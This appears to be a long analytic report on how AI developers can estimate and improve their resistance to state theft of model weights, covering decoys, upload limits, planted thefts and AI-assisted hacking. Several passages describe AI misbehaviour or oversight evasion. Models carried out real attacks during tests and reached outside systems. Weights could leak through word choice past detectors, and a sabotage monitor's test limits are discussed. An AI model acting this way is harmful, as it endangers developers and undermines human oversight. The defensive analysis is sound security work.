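The argument is therefore a problem for pessimists as well as optimists. If someone claims that a state will steal a developer's weights but gives no date, no number of years without a known theft can prove them wrong. Advice about defences has the same problem. As Herley points out, a new attack can always justify another security measure, but no observation can show that a measure is unnecessary, so companies tend to accumulate measures without knowing which ones matter.

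Adding a deadline makes a prediction of theft falsifiable only if people would notice the theft. Herley explicitly assumes that people recognise a bad outcome when it occurs. But if a theft can stay hidden, reaching 2028 without a known theft doesn't disprove the claim that a state will steal the weights by the end of 2027. An actual theft may also fail to disprove the company's claim that its weights are safe. Both claims are therefore harder to test than they are in Herley's account.

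Adaptive attackers add a further difficulty, which Herley does discuss. A weakness may go unused because attackers have found an easier way in, so companies with and without a particular defence may suffer incidents equally often. The defence can still be useful, because attackers may turn to the weakness once the company closes the easier route. Storm-0558, for example, switched to phishing as soon as Microsoft disabled the key the group had stolen.

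A clean record can still be useful under Herley's argument, because the argument concerns proof and most security decisions don't need proof. A fall from 20% to 2.4% proves nothing, but it could reasonably change how a company spends its money. Herley calls probabilistic methods very useful in practice if we assume realistic limits on attackers' abilities, knowledge and costs. Those limits are fairly easy to set for criminals but much harder for an OC5 operation.

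Herley proposes stating the conditions under which a security measure should make a visible difference. He considers "given a sufficiently motivated attacker" too vague, because people can always say that the attacker wasn't motivated enough. A company could instead claim that if testers with an administrator's password copy 100 gigabytes from the weight store, its security team will know within a day. That claim could be false, so passing repeated tests would be evidence for it.

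### How silence can become stronger evidence

The case against relying on clean records is strongest when detection is poor. *Missing data as data* uses burglary to illustrate this. Suppose some of a city's people report that they haven't been burgled, and the rest report nothing. We can be more confident that burglary is rare if 99% have reported than if only 10% have. A company can similarly improve its detection by searching more of its systems.

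Searching can turn up incidents that ordinary monitoring missed. A letter to Anthropic from Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress concerns incidents in which the company's models carried out real attacks during tests. The earliest happened in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began to review its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Until then, Anthropic had no known incidents of this kind, although its own files contained evidence of them.

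A search can also find no clear harm, as Anthropic's did after its human feedback traffic went eleven months without biology filters. According to The Next Web, the company had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent during that time. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from deliberate safety exercises, and 62 from neither. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the exercise transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

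This is much better evidence than the earlier absence of flags, which was no evidence of safety while the flagging was off. Yet Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low, and wrote that the discovery pointed to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

Anthropic was right to worry more after a search that found nothing alarming. The search was reassuring about the conversations it covered, but the company had also learned that it could miss a gap for eleven months. That was a reason to lower its estimate of d, the detection probability, for everything it hadn't searched. In the example above, cutting d from 0.9 to 0.5 would raise the chance of a hidden theft from 2.4% to 11%, even with no new evidence of theft.

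A search can only find traces that still exist. Anthropic had kept the transcripts, and the people who wrote them had little reason to expect such a review. A state stealing model weights may delete logs or use an employee's normal access, so a similar search would probably find a smaller share of thefts.

A company can also plant decoys, which are files, accounts or passwords that no legitimate user has reason to touch. It could, for example, store worthless weights next to the real ones and treat any attempt to copy them as an intrusion. Since normal work shouldn't set off the alarm, the security team has little reason to dismiss it. The decoy will catch a thief who copies everything in the folder, but a state that has recruited an engineer may know which files to avoid. The lack of an alarm is therefore stronger evidence against an intrusion when fewer people know about the decoy.

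Intelligence agencies may learn of a theft without relying on the company's own logs, perhaps by finding the stolen files on a foreign server. Warnings from outside are common in ordinary investigations. About a third of the victims in Mandiant's 2025 cases learned of the intrusion from an outsider other than the attacker. But an agency may keep quiet to protect a source, and the company rarely knows how closely the agency has been looking. The lack of a warning is therefore useful evidence of safety only if the agency has a good view of what the likely thieves are doing and has agreed to tell the company what it finds.

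Using these methods together detects more thefts. Suppose a search would reveal 30% of state thefts, a decoy 30% and an agency's warning 20%. If they fail independently, all three miss a theft with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 0.39, so d is 0.61. If none of them reveals a theft, an estimated 20% chance of theft falls to about 9%, compared with 18% when d is 0.1.

The three methods probably won't fail independently. A thief skilled enough to escape the search is also more likely than average to recognise the decoy, so the true d is lower. The agency's warning is the least likely to share this weakness, because the thief can't prevent it by deleting the company's logs. The company can test the first two methods with simulated thefts, but it would have to rely largely on the agency's word for the third.

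### What "no evidence of theft" means

When companies have not detected a compromise, they often say they found "no evidence" of one. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) is a good example because it describes what the company checked. In May, attackers put malware into TanStack, a widely used open-source library, infected two OpenAI employees' devices, and stole a limited set of login credentials from internal code repositories. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that anyone had accessed user data, compromised its production systems or intellectual property, or altered its software.

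Some parts of this statement have better support than others. The affected code repositories held the certificates that prove a program comes from OpenAI. The company reviewed every use of the old certificates in notarisation, Apple's security check for Mac software, and found no unexpected ones. Because the records were complete, the review would probably have revealed any fake program that had passed Apple's check.

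OpenAI also found no sign that the attackers had misused the stolen logins or come back later. It had hired an outside forensics firm and examined how accounts behaved. This evidence is useful but weaker, because a thief with a valid login can look much like an employee.

The statement also includes a Q&A, which asks whether OpenAI's products or user data were compromised. The answer begins with "No" and then repeats that the company has found no evidence of it. The search supports the second part. The plain "No" is a stronger claim, and it would be justified only if the search would almost certainly have found a compromise.

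Sharma writes in *The OpenAI TanStack incident shows why EU AI Act deployers need supplier evidence* that OpenAI's statement matters but "has a boundary". Readers can easily overlook that boundary when such statements become routine. Axios reported that OpenAI had used nearly the same words in April, after attackers tampered with a different software library.

OpenAI replaced its certificates even though it had found no evidence of misuse, and arranged that, from June, Macs would block new downloads signed with the old ones. This was sensible, because a stolen certificate loses most of its value once the owner revokes it. A developer has no similar precaution if a weak search misses a theft of its model weights, because it can't revoke them.

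A company can truthfully report "no evidence of theft" either because nothing was stolen or because it had no way to detect the theft. The CIA could truthfully have said it for about a year after an employee stole its hacking tools, because the network that held them had no monitoring that would have produced evidence. To judge such a statement, a reader needs to know which systems the company searched, how far back its logs went and what kind of thief the search could have detected.

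The company might be more informative by reporting that it searched 13 months of complete transfer logs from the weight store and that the same search had found eight of ten simulated thefts. A reader who had put the chance of a theft at 20% could then lower it to about 5% for thieves who work like the testers. For an OC5 operation with methods that the testers don't have, the estimate should stay much closer to 20%.

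## What can be measured that bears on state attackers?

Some measurements bear on state attackers much more directly than patch delay or phishing results do. A company can compare its defences with a standard written for an OC5 attacker, count the people and machines that can reach the weights, limit how fast data can leave, and stage thefts to see whether its security team notices. None of these involves a real OC5 operation, so the company has to argue for what each measurement shows about one, and some of those arguments are much stronger than others.

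### Distance from the SL5 standard

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort founded in March 2025, brings together security staff from AI developers, data centre operators and government. It wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of choosing to. Its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), is designed to defend against RAND's OC5 attacker. It contains 43 controls in ten families, such as access control, personnel security and supply chain risk.

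The draft adds stricter instructions to NIST SP 800-53, a large catalogue of security controls from the US standards institute. For example, the catalogue requires an organisation to get two people's approval for whatever actions it considers sensitive. The draft applies this above all to operations on protected models, and requires at least one of the two people to hold the highest of five clearance levels.

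Under the draft, the weights stay in isolated "weight enclaves". Each enclave is inside a single building and runs only approved, signed software. The enclaves are inside a larger network that has no outside connections. The buildings follow US government rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence, with shielding against electromagnetic leaks.

A company can count the controls it has yet to meet, but the count can mislead. A company that meets 42 of the 43 controls scores 98%, even if the missing one is the limit on data leaving the enclave. A full score wouldn't amount to SL5 either, because this version covers only work that takes years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. Thiergart and colleagues write that SL5 needs many other controls.

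The draft does require some evidence that the controls work. The company must run exfiltration tests, in which testers try to get data out, though it chooses how often. Before accepting AI chips, it must test a sample to confirm that the host computer can't read the chips' protected memory and that the chips reject unsigned firmware. Chips in use must also prove cryptographically which firmware they started with. But the company's own chief security officer or site security manager approves the buildings. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether this self-certification provides meaningful assurance.

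A company that passed all these checks could argue from its system's design that a thief has no practical way to take the weights, provided the chips protect their memory, the data limit holds and nobody can act alone. The company can test several of those premises, but it can't test whether the list is complete, and nobody has watched an OC5 operation fail against such a system. Engineers make the same kind of argument for a new bridge, but they have records of how thousands of earlier bridges behaved, and they are designing for traffic rather than for an attacker looking for the weakest beam.

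Some premises don't hold yet. According to the draft, memory isolation on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still depends on the host's processor, and chip makers' commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. Without government help, private background checks may not be enough against a state, and no known method reliably detects training data that a skilled attacker has tampered with. A board would probably learn more from a list of such unproven premises than from the number of controls in place.

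*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns against "compliance that does not deliver meaningful security" and recommends basing standards on the attacks organisations actually face. This is good advice for defending against most attackers, but it is hard to follow for OC5 because their operations rarely become public.

No developer is likely to close the gap soon. The SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that current best practice falls short of SL5 and that, on the present path, AI will likely automate AI research before anyone reaches that level.

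In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet build an SL5 system. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, published in August 2026, proposes a design for SL5 facilities that only run finished models, and concludes that companies could build them now with proven technology. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts and uses data diodes, hardware that lets data pass in only one direction. It also uses mathematical proofs that a component does what its specification requires (formal methods).

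A proof of this kind is stronger evidence than testing because it covers every input the specification allows, not just those somebody tried. But it covers only what is in the specification, so if the engineers left out electromagnetic leaks or a bribed technician, the weights may still be at risk even though the proof is valid.

The design also heavily restricts operations. The software is fixed, connections are limited and few people may enter, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A developer that kept one copy of a model in such a facility would probably have other copies where it trains and studies the model, and a thief would target those.

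### How many people and machines can reach the weights

Anyone stealing weights has to reach a copy of them, so the number of people and machines with access is closely related to a step in every theft. That number may be larger than a board expects. Thiergart said in her 2025 talk that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though she expected developers to move them into data centres.

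Suppose each person with access has a 0.1% chance per year of working for a foreign service, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is 63% with 1,000 people and 2% with 20. If copying the weights takes two people, the chance that a service has at least two is 26% with 1,000 people and 0.02% with 20. A smaller access list therefore helps much more when the company also enforces a two-person rule.

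The independence assumption is too favorable to the company, because intelligence services choose whom to approach. A service able to work on 20 people for two years can approach everyone on the short list, or the 20 most promising people on the long one. The short list still helps, since a company can vet and monitor 20 people far more closely than 1,000, but the benefit against an OC5 operation is probably smaller than calculated.

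Companies can also undercount. An access list usually shows who has permission to read the weights today, but it may omit administrators who could give themselves permission, the cloud provider's staff, and technicians who service the machines. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo's proposal for a national security programme, reprints the list of attack routes from RAND's 2024 study, which Nevo worked on. That list includes additional, less secure copies of sensitive data. A company could check its count by giving testers an ordinary researcher's account and asking them to find every copy they can read.

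### How fast data can leave

Model weights are unusually large for a secret. A thief can send a stolen password in a fraction of a second, but 2 terabytes of weights take 4.4 hours over a 1 gigabit per second connection, and 18.5 days if the company limits the connection to 10 megabits per second.

Even 18.5 days is short compared with how long spies stay hidden. The median espionage case in Mandiant's 2025 data lasted 122 days, long enough to copy the weights six times at 10 megabits per second. Intruders in the BRICKSTORM campaign stayed for 393 days on average, long enough for 21 copies. Limiting transfers to that speed therefore helps only if somebody notices the copying within 18.5 days.

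The table shows how the chance of noticing an intruder in time changes with the limit, assuming that the chance of discovery is the same every day and that the company discovers half of all intruders within 122 days.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy 2 terabytes | Chance of discovery before the copy is complete |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 0.1% |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 10% |
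| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 65% |
| 100 kilobits per second | 5.1 years | More than 99.9% |

The 122-day median comes only from discovered intrusions, which biases these chances upward. If half of all spies were never discovered, the second row would fall to 5% and the third to about 33%. There is also a downward bias, because few of Mandiant's clients would have been counting every byte that left one particular system. A company that does so may notice a slow copy much sooner than a quiet intruder.

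The copying times also assume that the thief uses the whole connection, takes all the files without shrinking them, and has no other way to get them out. If the thief hid the copy in ordinary traffic and used only a tenth of the capacity, the 18.5 days would become 185. If the thief first rounded the weights to a quarter of their original size, which usually reduces the model's quality somewhat, the copy would take 4.6 days. Under the original assumptions, a 200-gigabyte model would take less than two days.

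At the lowest speed in the table, the company hardly needs to detect the copying, because the model would probably be obsolete before the copy was complete. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce a limit of this kind, so that it holds "even if attempts go undetected", but they leave each organisation to set the speed according to the size of its model and the threat. Anthropic claims less for its own limits. In its February risk report, it says they make copying multi-terabyte weights "more time-consuming and detectable", but it doesn't publish the speed.

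A company that sells access to its model would find a strict upload limit difficult, because its answers to customers also have to leave the data centre. *preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this may be manageable. A developer whose model generated far more text than it was trained on would usually do better to train a larger model, so the total output of its best model may be roughly the same size as the weights. The company could also compress the output heavily by having a weaker model predict most of it. The post estimates about a 25% chance that such a limit would cheaply force thieves to enter the building, and about a 60% chance that it would be a useful extra defence.

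Both figures are one person's guesses, made without access to the developers' data. A later comment under the post argued for the idea less strongly, because developers had begun to favour smaller models. Another commenter pointed out that a thief could spread a leak across many conversations. At 128 bytes per conversation, a 0.64-terabyte model would take 550 months to leak over 10 million conversations a month, or five and a half months over a billion a month.

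A hacked server could hide such a leak in its choice of words, since a model can phrase almost any answer in several ways. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) tests a statistical check that can run after every answer without the risk of a false alarm growing over time. The check quickly caught simulated leaks that ignored the random numbers the model uses to pick words. After 250 answers, it had still missed some leaks that took those numbers into account and carried only a few hundredths of a bit per token.

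At 0.03 bits per token, leaking 2 terabytes of weights would take about 530 trillion tokens. A service producing a trillion tokens a day would need about a year and a half to generate that many, and the thief would have to collect all of its answers. A 256-bit encryption key, however, would take only about 8,500 tokens. Under the draft SL5 standard, large transfers between enclaves travel on encrypted physical media, so a thief who stole the disks could get the key through a channel too slow to leak the weights.

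Nor does a limit protect research ideas, which RAND notes can leak through a conversation or a visible screen.

A company should therefore report the fastest speed that testers achieved while trying to get around the limit, not the speed in the settings. The settings wouldn't show a second network connection that somebody added for maintenance.

### How much the company can see

Log coverage is the share of a company's devices, accounts and suppliers that produce records its security team can search. It limits what the team can detect by itself. If only 60% of possible thefts would involve a machine that records activity, the team can detect at most 60% of them from its logs, however good its analysts are.

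The ceiling can be much lower against a state, which may look for the gaps. Kutscher notes that routers and similar devices have little storage, so investigators often find few traces on them even when they know where to look. He recommends sending these devices' logs to a central store and keeping them well beyond the usual 90 days. Central storage makes it harder for an intruder to erase the evidence by cleaning up the device itself.

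As with patch delay, an overall percentage can hide the few devices that matter most, such as the routers between the weight store and the internet. It would be more useful to trace each path from the outside to the weights and report how many devices on it produce logs and how many days the company keeps them. The company could also report how many suppliers with access to its systems have agreed to hand over their logs after an incident.

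A company's count of its devices may also be wrong. If it has logs from 950 of 1,000 known devices but has forgotten another 250, its true coverage is 76%. It can estimate how many devices are missing from its count by comparing two separate lists. Suppose a network scan finds 900 devices and purchase records contain 800, with 720 on both. The scan found 90% of the devices in the purchase records, so it probably found about 90% of all devices, and the true total is about 1,000. Together the lists contain 980 different devices, so about 20 are on neither. The estimate will be too low if the same devices tend to be missing from both lists, as old equipment from an acquired firm might be.

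A company with high log coverage can still miss a theft. To catch Storm-0558, the State Department needed a log that recorded the activity, a good alert, and analysts willing to follow it up. Low coverage is more informative, because a company with no logs from its weight store can be sure that its clean record there is very weak evidence that nothing was stolen.

### Planted thefts

The most direct way to estimate d, the chance that the company would learn of a theft, is to stage thefts. Without telling the security team, testers might copy a worthless file as large as the weights out of the store, log in with a dormant administrator account, or put a harmless program on a router. The company then counts how many of these acts the team reports.

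If the team catches all 20 thefts, its miss rate could still be as high as 14%, because a team that misses 14% of thefts has about a 5% chance of catching 20 in a row. After n catches and no misses, the upper limit on the miss rate at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The company would need 59 catches in a row to lower the limit to 5%, and 299 to lower it to 1%.

Small tests with some misses leave much more doubt. A team that catches eight of ten test attacks has an estimated d of 0.8, but the company can be 95% confident only that d is above about 0.49. If d is 0.49, a record with no detections would lower a board's estimate of the chance of a theft from 20% to 11%, compared with 5% if d is 0.8.

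These limits apply only to thefts like the planted ones. Twenty attempts to copy a large file over the network are good evidence about network copying and almost none about an employee who leaves with a disk. If only half of a state's realistic methods resembled the tests, catching all 20 would support a d of at least 0.43 across all its methods, assuming the state doesn't deliberately choose from the other half.

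Anthropic's tests of its AI monitor show how such results can overstate how well the whole system works. The monitor looks for sabotage by Claude, not for intruders. Besides the 187 simulated attempts mentioned earlier, Anthropic edited five real work sessions to include malicious actions, and the monitor caught all five. With only five tests, the miss rate could still be as high as 45%. Anthropic also says it didn't refine the edits against a monitor, so the results don't show how well the monitor would do against someone who had studied it.

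The monitor is also only the first stage of review. It runs on at least 10% of Claude's code edits and commands for more than 90% of employees, though each run also covers the earlier steps of the session. It flags about 10,000 cases a week. A second model then removes common false alarms and summarises the rest, and a researcher reads the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. Anthropic tested the monitor but not the second model.

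A company trying to detect theft of its model weights would need to know how often logging, flagging and follow-up all succeed. If its logs cover half of the relevant activity, its tools flag 91% of logged thefts, and analysts correctly follow up 80% of those flags, the overall detection rate, d, is 0.5 × 0.91 × 0.8, or about 36%. A simulated theft that ends when the tool raises an alert measures only the first two steps, which together give about 46%. Continuing the test until someone alerts the head of security measures all three steps.

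Planted tests also become less informative if the same testers use the same tricks every quarter, because the security team will learn to recognise the testers. The company can reduce this problem by changing the methods, keeping the dates secret, and grading its alerts on different planted thefts from the ones it used to adjust them.

### Attack exercises

In an attack exercise, testers try to reach a goal, such as the weight store, by any route they can find. Banks have the best-developed version. The Bank of England introduced its scheme, CBEST, in 2014, and the European Central Bank published a similar framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018. Specialists study which real groups might attack a bank and how those groups work. Testers then imitate those groups on the bank's live systems for several weeks or months, while only a few employees know about the test. EU law now requires important financial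 firms to undergo these tests, generally every three years.

If the testers reach the weights, they prove that the company's defences are too weak to stop a state, since a state can do anything the testers did. A failed attempt shows little about whether the defences would stop a state, because the testers have far less labour and fewer methods. Ten people working for 12 weeks amount to 2.3 person-years, compared with 3,000 for the OC5 operation described earlier. Testers also can't actually blackmail an engineer, and their scenarios come from attacks that somebody has discovered, while OC5 operations can use methods years ahead of public knowledge.

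Nevo proposes narrowing this gap with quarterly exercises led by the National Security Agency, US Cyber Command and the CIA. The teams would use zero-days and physical break-ins, and would sometimes start with an insider's login to simulate a recruited employee. If such a team failed to get in, that would be much stronger evidence of resistance than a commercial firm's failure. However, the agencies might hold back their most valuable tools because each use risks exposing them, and the company could not tell how hard they had tried.

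An exercise in which the testers fail to reach the weights is more informative if they report how far they got and what stopped them. A team that ran out of time at the last barrier gives much less reassurance than one that never got past the first. The company can also start the next exercise where the last one stopped, to test every barrier and not just the outer ones.

### Attacker costs and expert judgement

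A company can also estimate the lowest cost of a successful theft. Suppose six testers reach the weights in a month for $200,000. The company then knows that a state could do it for about that much or less, and that a crime syndicate could afford it too. If the testers fail, the company learns only that people with their skills probably need more than $200,000.

Cost estimates can help distinguish between OC4 and OC5. If new defences raise the cost of the cheapest attack route from $2 million to $20 million, they put it beyond RAND's $10 million limit for an OC4 operation. That would greatly improve protection against routine state operations. It would change little for a top-priority operation, because $20 million is only 2% of the largest OC5 budget.

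Nobody can check such estimates well at the upper end. Brokers' price lists for zero-days give some idea of what an attack on a common phone or browser costs, but an AI developer also depends on specialised software and hardware with few public prices. A state can reuse tools it already has. The estimates cover only the cheapest route the company has thought of, so the true cost may be much lower but is unlikely to be much higher.

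Where companies have no measurements, they have to ask experts. Structured methods are more disciplined than a meeting in which the most senior person speaks first. Each expert privately gives a probability, with reasons, and may revise it after seeing the others' arguments. In Roger Cooke's well-known method, experts also answer questions to which the organisers already know the answers, and the estimates of those who do well get more weight.

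The company could write such questions from its own tests, for example asking how many of the next 20 planted thefts the security team will catch. The answers would expose experts who are badly overconfident. They would be weaker evidence about who can judge an OC5 operation, because an expert may understand the company's alerts well and know nothing about a foreign service's secret tools. Former intelligence officers may know more, but they often can't explain their reasons, so the other experts can't challenge them.

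The company should also keep the individual answers. If five experts put the chance that an OC5 operation would succeed at 2%, 5%, 10%, 40% and 70%, the average is about 25%, which none of them believes. The board would learn more from why one expert said 2% and another 70%. The experts may disagree about something the company can test, such as whether the limit on outgoing data holds, or about something it can't, such as how many zero-days a foreign service has.

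## Does AI-assisted hacking narrow the gap between criminals and states?

AI tools have brought criminals closer to states in finding software flaws, in speed and in how much work a few people can do. They have done much less to give criminals recruited insiders, access to buildings or a reason to wait for years. Routine metrics mostly reflect criminal attacks, so they should become better evidence of resistance to states as criminals take up state methods. But states have the same tools, and a company's score from last year may be a weaker guide to how well it would withstand this year's attackers.

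### A network takeover for $168

The clearest evidence that hacking skill has become cheap comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests frontier models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models took over the institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated company network for testing attacks, in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the model succeeded in all 12 runs.

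In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish an easier AISI range, a small, weakly defended network with a planted 32-step attack route. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts in AISI's tests. Zero Energy, the network in the December test, has stronger controls and no planted route, so the models had to find their own. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the safeguards that make the public versions refuse such work. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The result shows that the model has the skill to get through a well-designed network, but it does not show that a criminal with an ordinary account could do the same to a defended company.

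The safeguards are a real but incomplete obstacle. SecurityWeek reports that in OpenAI's own testing, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, 20 attempts would give an 83% chance of at least one success. In practice, the chance would probably be lower because the attempts would resemble each other and OpenAI might close the account before one succeeded.

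Even with these reservations, a median cost of $168 per run is low on RAND's scale. An OC1 amateur's $1,000 budget would pay for five runs. As skill gets cheaper, attackers in every category become more dangerous, even though the category definitions stay the same. A network that could probably stop a $1,000 attacker in 2024 may no longer be able to, even if its owner has changed nothing and all its metrics are the same.

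*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a firm that tests models' hacking abilities, found large gains on some tasks but provides little evidence about stealth, which matters most to a spy. On hard challenges involving real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 39% of the time, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On tasks that required evading detection, both models succeeded only about half the time. Neither solved any challenges in Irregular's top class, Elite.

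### Lone operators and small groups

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes real attackers who used Claude between December 2025 and August 2026. It argues that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state operations and individuals. In one case, a single French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks, and used a previously unknown flaw to take over at least four websites. The activist ran the campaign for a month on AI access stolen from paying customers.

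A group of Chinese speakers, two of them undergraduates in Hunan, set up AI agents that searched for flaws around the clock. One of the group's projects turned up more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The group targeted about fifty organisations, including government agencies in several countries. Criminals whom Anthropic suspects of links to the ShinyHunters extortion group went from one stolen login token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

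States have gained from AI too. Anthropic also found a Russian espionage operation that used AI agents to check whether security products recognised its malware and to rebuild the malware until they didn't. Anthropic's evidence is consistent with public reporting that links the operation to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for the Russian group behind the SolarWinds attack. That group may once have needed 1,000 engineers for a single operation, but it can now automate much of its routine work.

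Anthropic concludes that the sophistication of an attack no longer reliably indicates who is behind it. The evidence supports this well for the methods used in its cases, but the word "collapsed" is too strong. Anthropic chose its most notable cases and says they aren't typical. The activist broke into websites, and the Hunan group carried out its hands-on intrusions only against victims in China. None of these targets was as well protected as a frontier developer's store of model weights should be.

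Another case comes closer to the theft of model weights. A Russian-speaking criminal who had previously attacked hotel booking companies attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. The criminal wanted to use a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't yet released, rather than copy its weights, and tried more than a dozen ways of getting access, all of which failed. So at least one criminal now wants something that a state might also want, and AI let that person try many companies quickly.

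Anthropic can see only attackers who use Claude. For a top-priority operation, an intelligence service would probably choose a model that no American company can monitor. The cases are therefore much better evidence of progress by weak attackers than by the strongest ones.

### More attacks through familiar weaknesses

By making skill easier to obtain, AI has begun to affect the number of attacks, but so far it hasn't changed the weaknesses they exploit. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on security, wrote on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. As Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the agency found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but said that none of the weaknesses were new. Standard good practice would have prevented nearly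 all the attacks it had seen.

Three weeks earlier, British officials had said that a record number of newly discovered flaws had not yet led to a corresponding rise in exploitation, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). Both statements can be true, since attacks may have risen markedly but much less than the number of known flaws.

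The NCSC's finding makes routine metrics more useful against criminals. The agency warned that attackers can now take minutes to find a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. Developers therefore have less time to find such keys, whoever the attacker is. The FBI has also warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex, a tool that directs AI agents through an attack.

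However, the NCSC also described these tools as noisy and easy to detect, at least for now. Catching every attack that uses them doesn't show that a team can catch quieter attackers. The team's median dwell time may even fall because so many of the new intruders are quick and easy to spot, as Mandiant's did when ransomware spread.

Criminals may not have to rely on commercial models for long. AISI found that leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, matched the hacking ability of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, down from a gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. If the same gap held for GPT-6.2 Astra, criminals could have a comparable model by about the middle of 2027, with no provider to refuse their requests or close their accounts. AISI cautions that its comparison doesn't predict whether open models will match the most recent jumps in ability.

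### What AI gives criminals and what states keep

An OC5 operation involves much more than skilled hacking. The table sets out where AI probably narrows the gap.

| Advantage of an OC5 operation | What AI gives a criminal | What the state keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | Automated searches that can turn up zero-days | A stockpile built up over years |
| Labour | Agents that do the work of a small team | Specialists with methods the public doesn't know |
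| Speed | Intrusions that take hours | Very little |
| Compromised suppliers | Faster attacks on software firms and their customers | Tampering with chips and equipment before delivery |
| Recruited insiders | More convincing messages to employees | Case officers, blackmail and legal protection for the recruit |
| Physical access and interception | Almost nothing | Entry teams and control of communications networks |
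| Patience | A cheaper way to maintain access | A reason to wait years without being paid |

The ability to attack through suppliers is the hardest state advantage to classify. One of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates broke into a software provider and took data from about 200 of its customers, so reaching many victims through one supplier is no longer a state speciality. But hiding a backdoor in a supplier's hardware requires access to factories or shipments, which a better AI model doesn't provide.

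Criminals and states also have different motives, which limits how far AI can narrow the gap between them. The NCSC judges in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI is unlikely to change what hostile groups fundamentally want, though it will very likely make them faster and more efficient. Even a gang with a state's hacking skill would usually leave a difficult target for an easier one, whereas an OC5 operation would keep pursuing the same target.

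### Criminals as a better sample

Criminals with better tools could make a company's security record more informative about its resistance to states, because they would try routes that previously only states used. With good hygiene, the invented company from earlier had a 4% chance of a criminal break-in and a 72% chance of a state one, because the state could also get in through a zero-day (40%), a compromised supplier (30%) or a recruited employee (30%).

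Suppose AI gives the criminal the same 40% chance as the state of getting in with a zero-day. The criminal's overall chance of getting in rises from 4% to 42%, and the company starts having break-ins that it couldn't have predicted from its patching record. It responds by taking exposed systems offline and isolating the rest, which cuts the chance that a zero-day works to 4% for both attackers. The criminal's overall chance then falls to 8%, and the state's falls from 72% to 55%.

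Before AI, a state would still have had a 71% chance of breaking into a company that had closed every route available to criminals. Now that chance would be 51%, through the supplier or the recruited employee. A clean record against criminals with AI would therefore be better evidence of resistance to states than a clean record was before. The company would also learn about some of its weaknesses sooner, because criminals would exploit them and demand a ransom.

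Some evidence already suggests that capable AI attackers rely on ordinary weaknesses. During security tests in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems outside the tests. In most cases they used basic methods such as reusing exposed passwords, as Martin reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026). Routine metrics cover several of these methods. A state might behave differently, because a model in a test has no particular need to save its simplest methods or hide its best ones.

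### Baselines that expire

The same tools could raise the state's chance of success without changing the company's figures for patch delay, phishing results or login coverage. If AI raised the chance that a state's zero-day works from 40% to 70%, the state's overall chance against the company with good hygiene would rise from 72% to 86%.

AI hacking ability has been growing fast enough to make a difference within a single year. AISI measures the length of the security tasks that models can complete on their own by how long a human expert would need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in February 2026 AISI estimated that this length, at 80% reliability, had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate it grows almost sixfold in a year, and newer models have exceeded the projection. A company that passed an attack exercise in December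 2025 therefore learned rather little about whether it could withstand an attacker in December 2026.

Cost estimates also go out of date. A tenfold fall in the price of skilled work could bring the $20 million attack route in the earlier example back within the budget of an OC4 operation. The fall would matter less if most of the money went to bribes or physical entry.

Even patch delay can become a poor measure of exposure when the number of fixes rises. NCSC head Richard Horne said in November that large technology providers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. A company that receives 100 important fixes a month and takes seven days to install each one has about 23 known flaws open on an average day. If the number of fixes rises to 400 a month, it has about 93 open, even though its patch delay is still seven days.

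Faster discovery also hurts states, because defenders may find and fix flaws that states have kept secret. At the 5.7% yearly disclosure rate in RAND's zero-day study, a flaw has an 84% chance of staying secret for three years. If AI raised that rate to 30%, the chance would fall to 34%. States would have to replace their stockpiles much more often, though AI would also help them find replacements.

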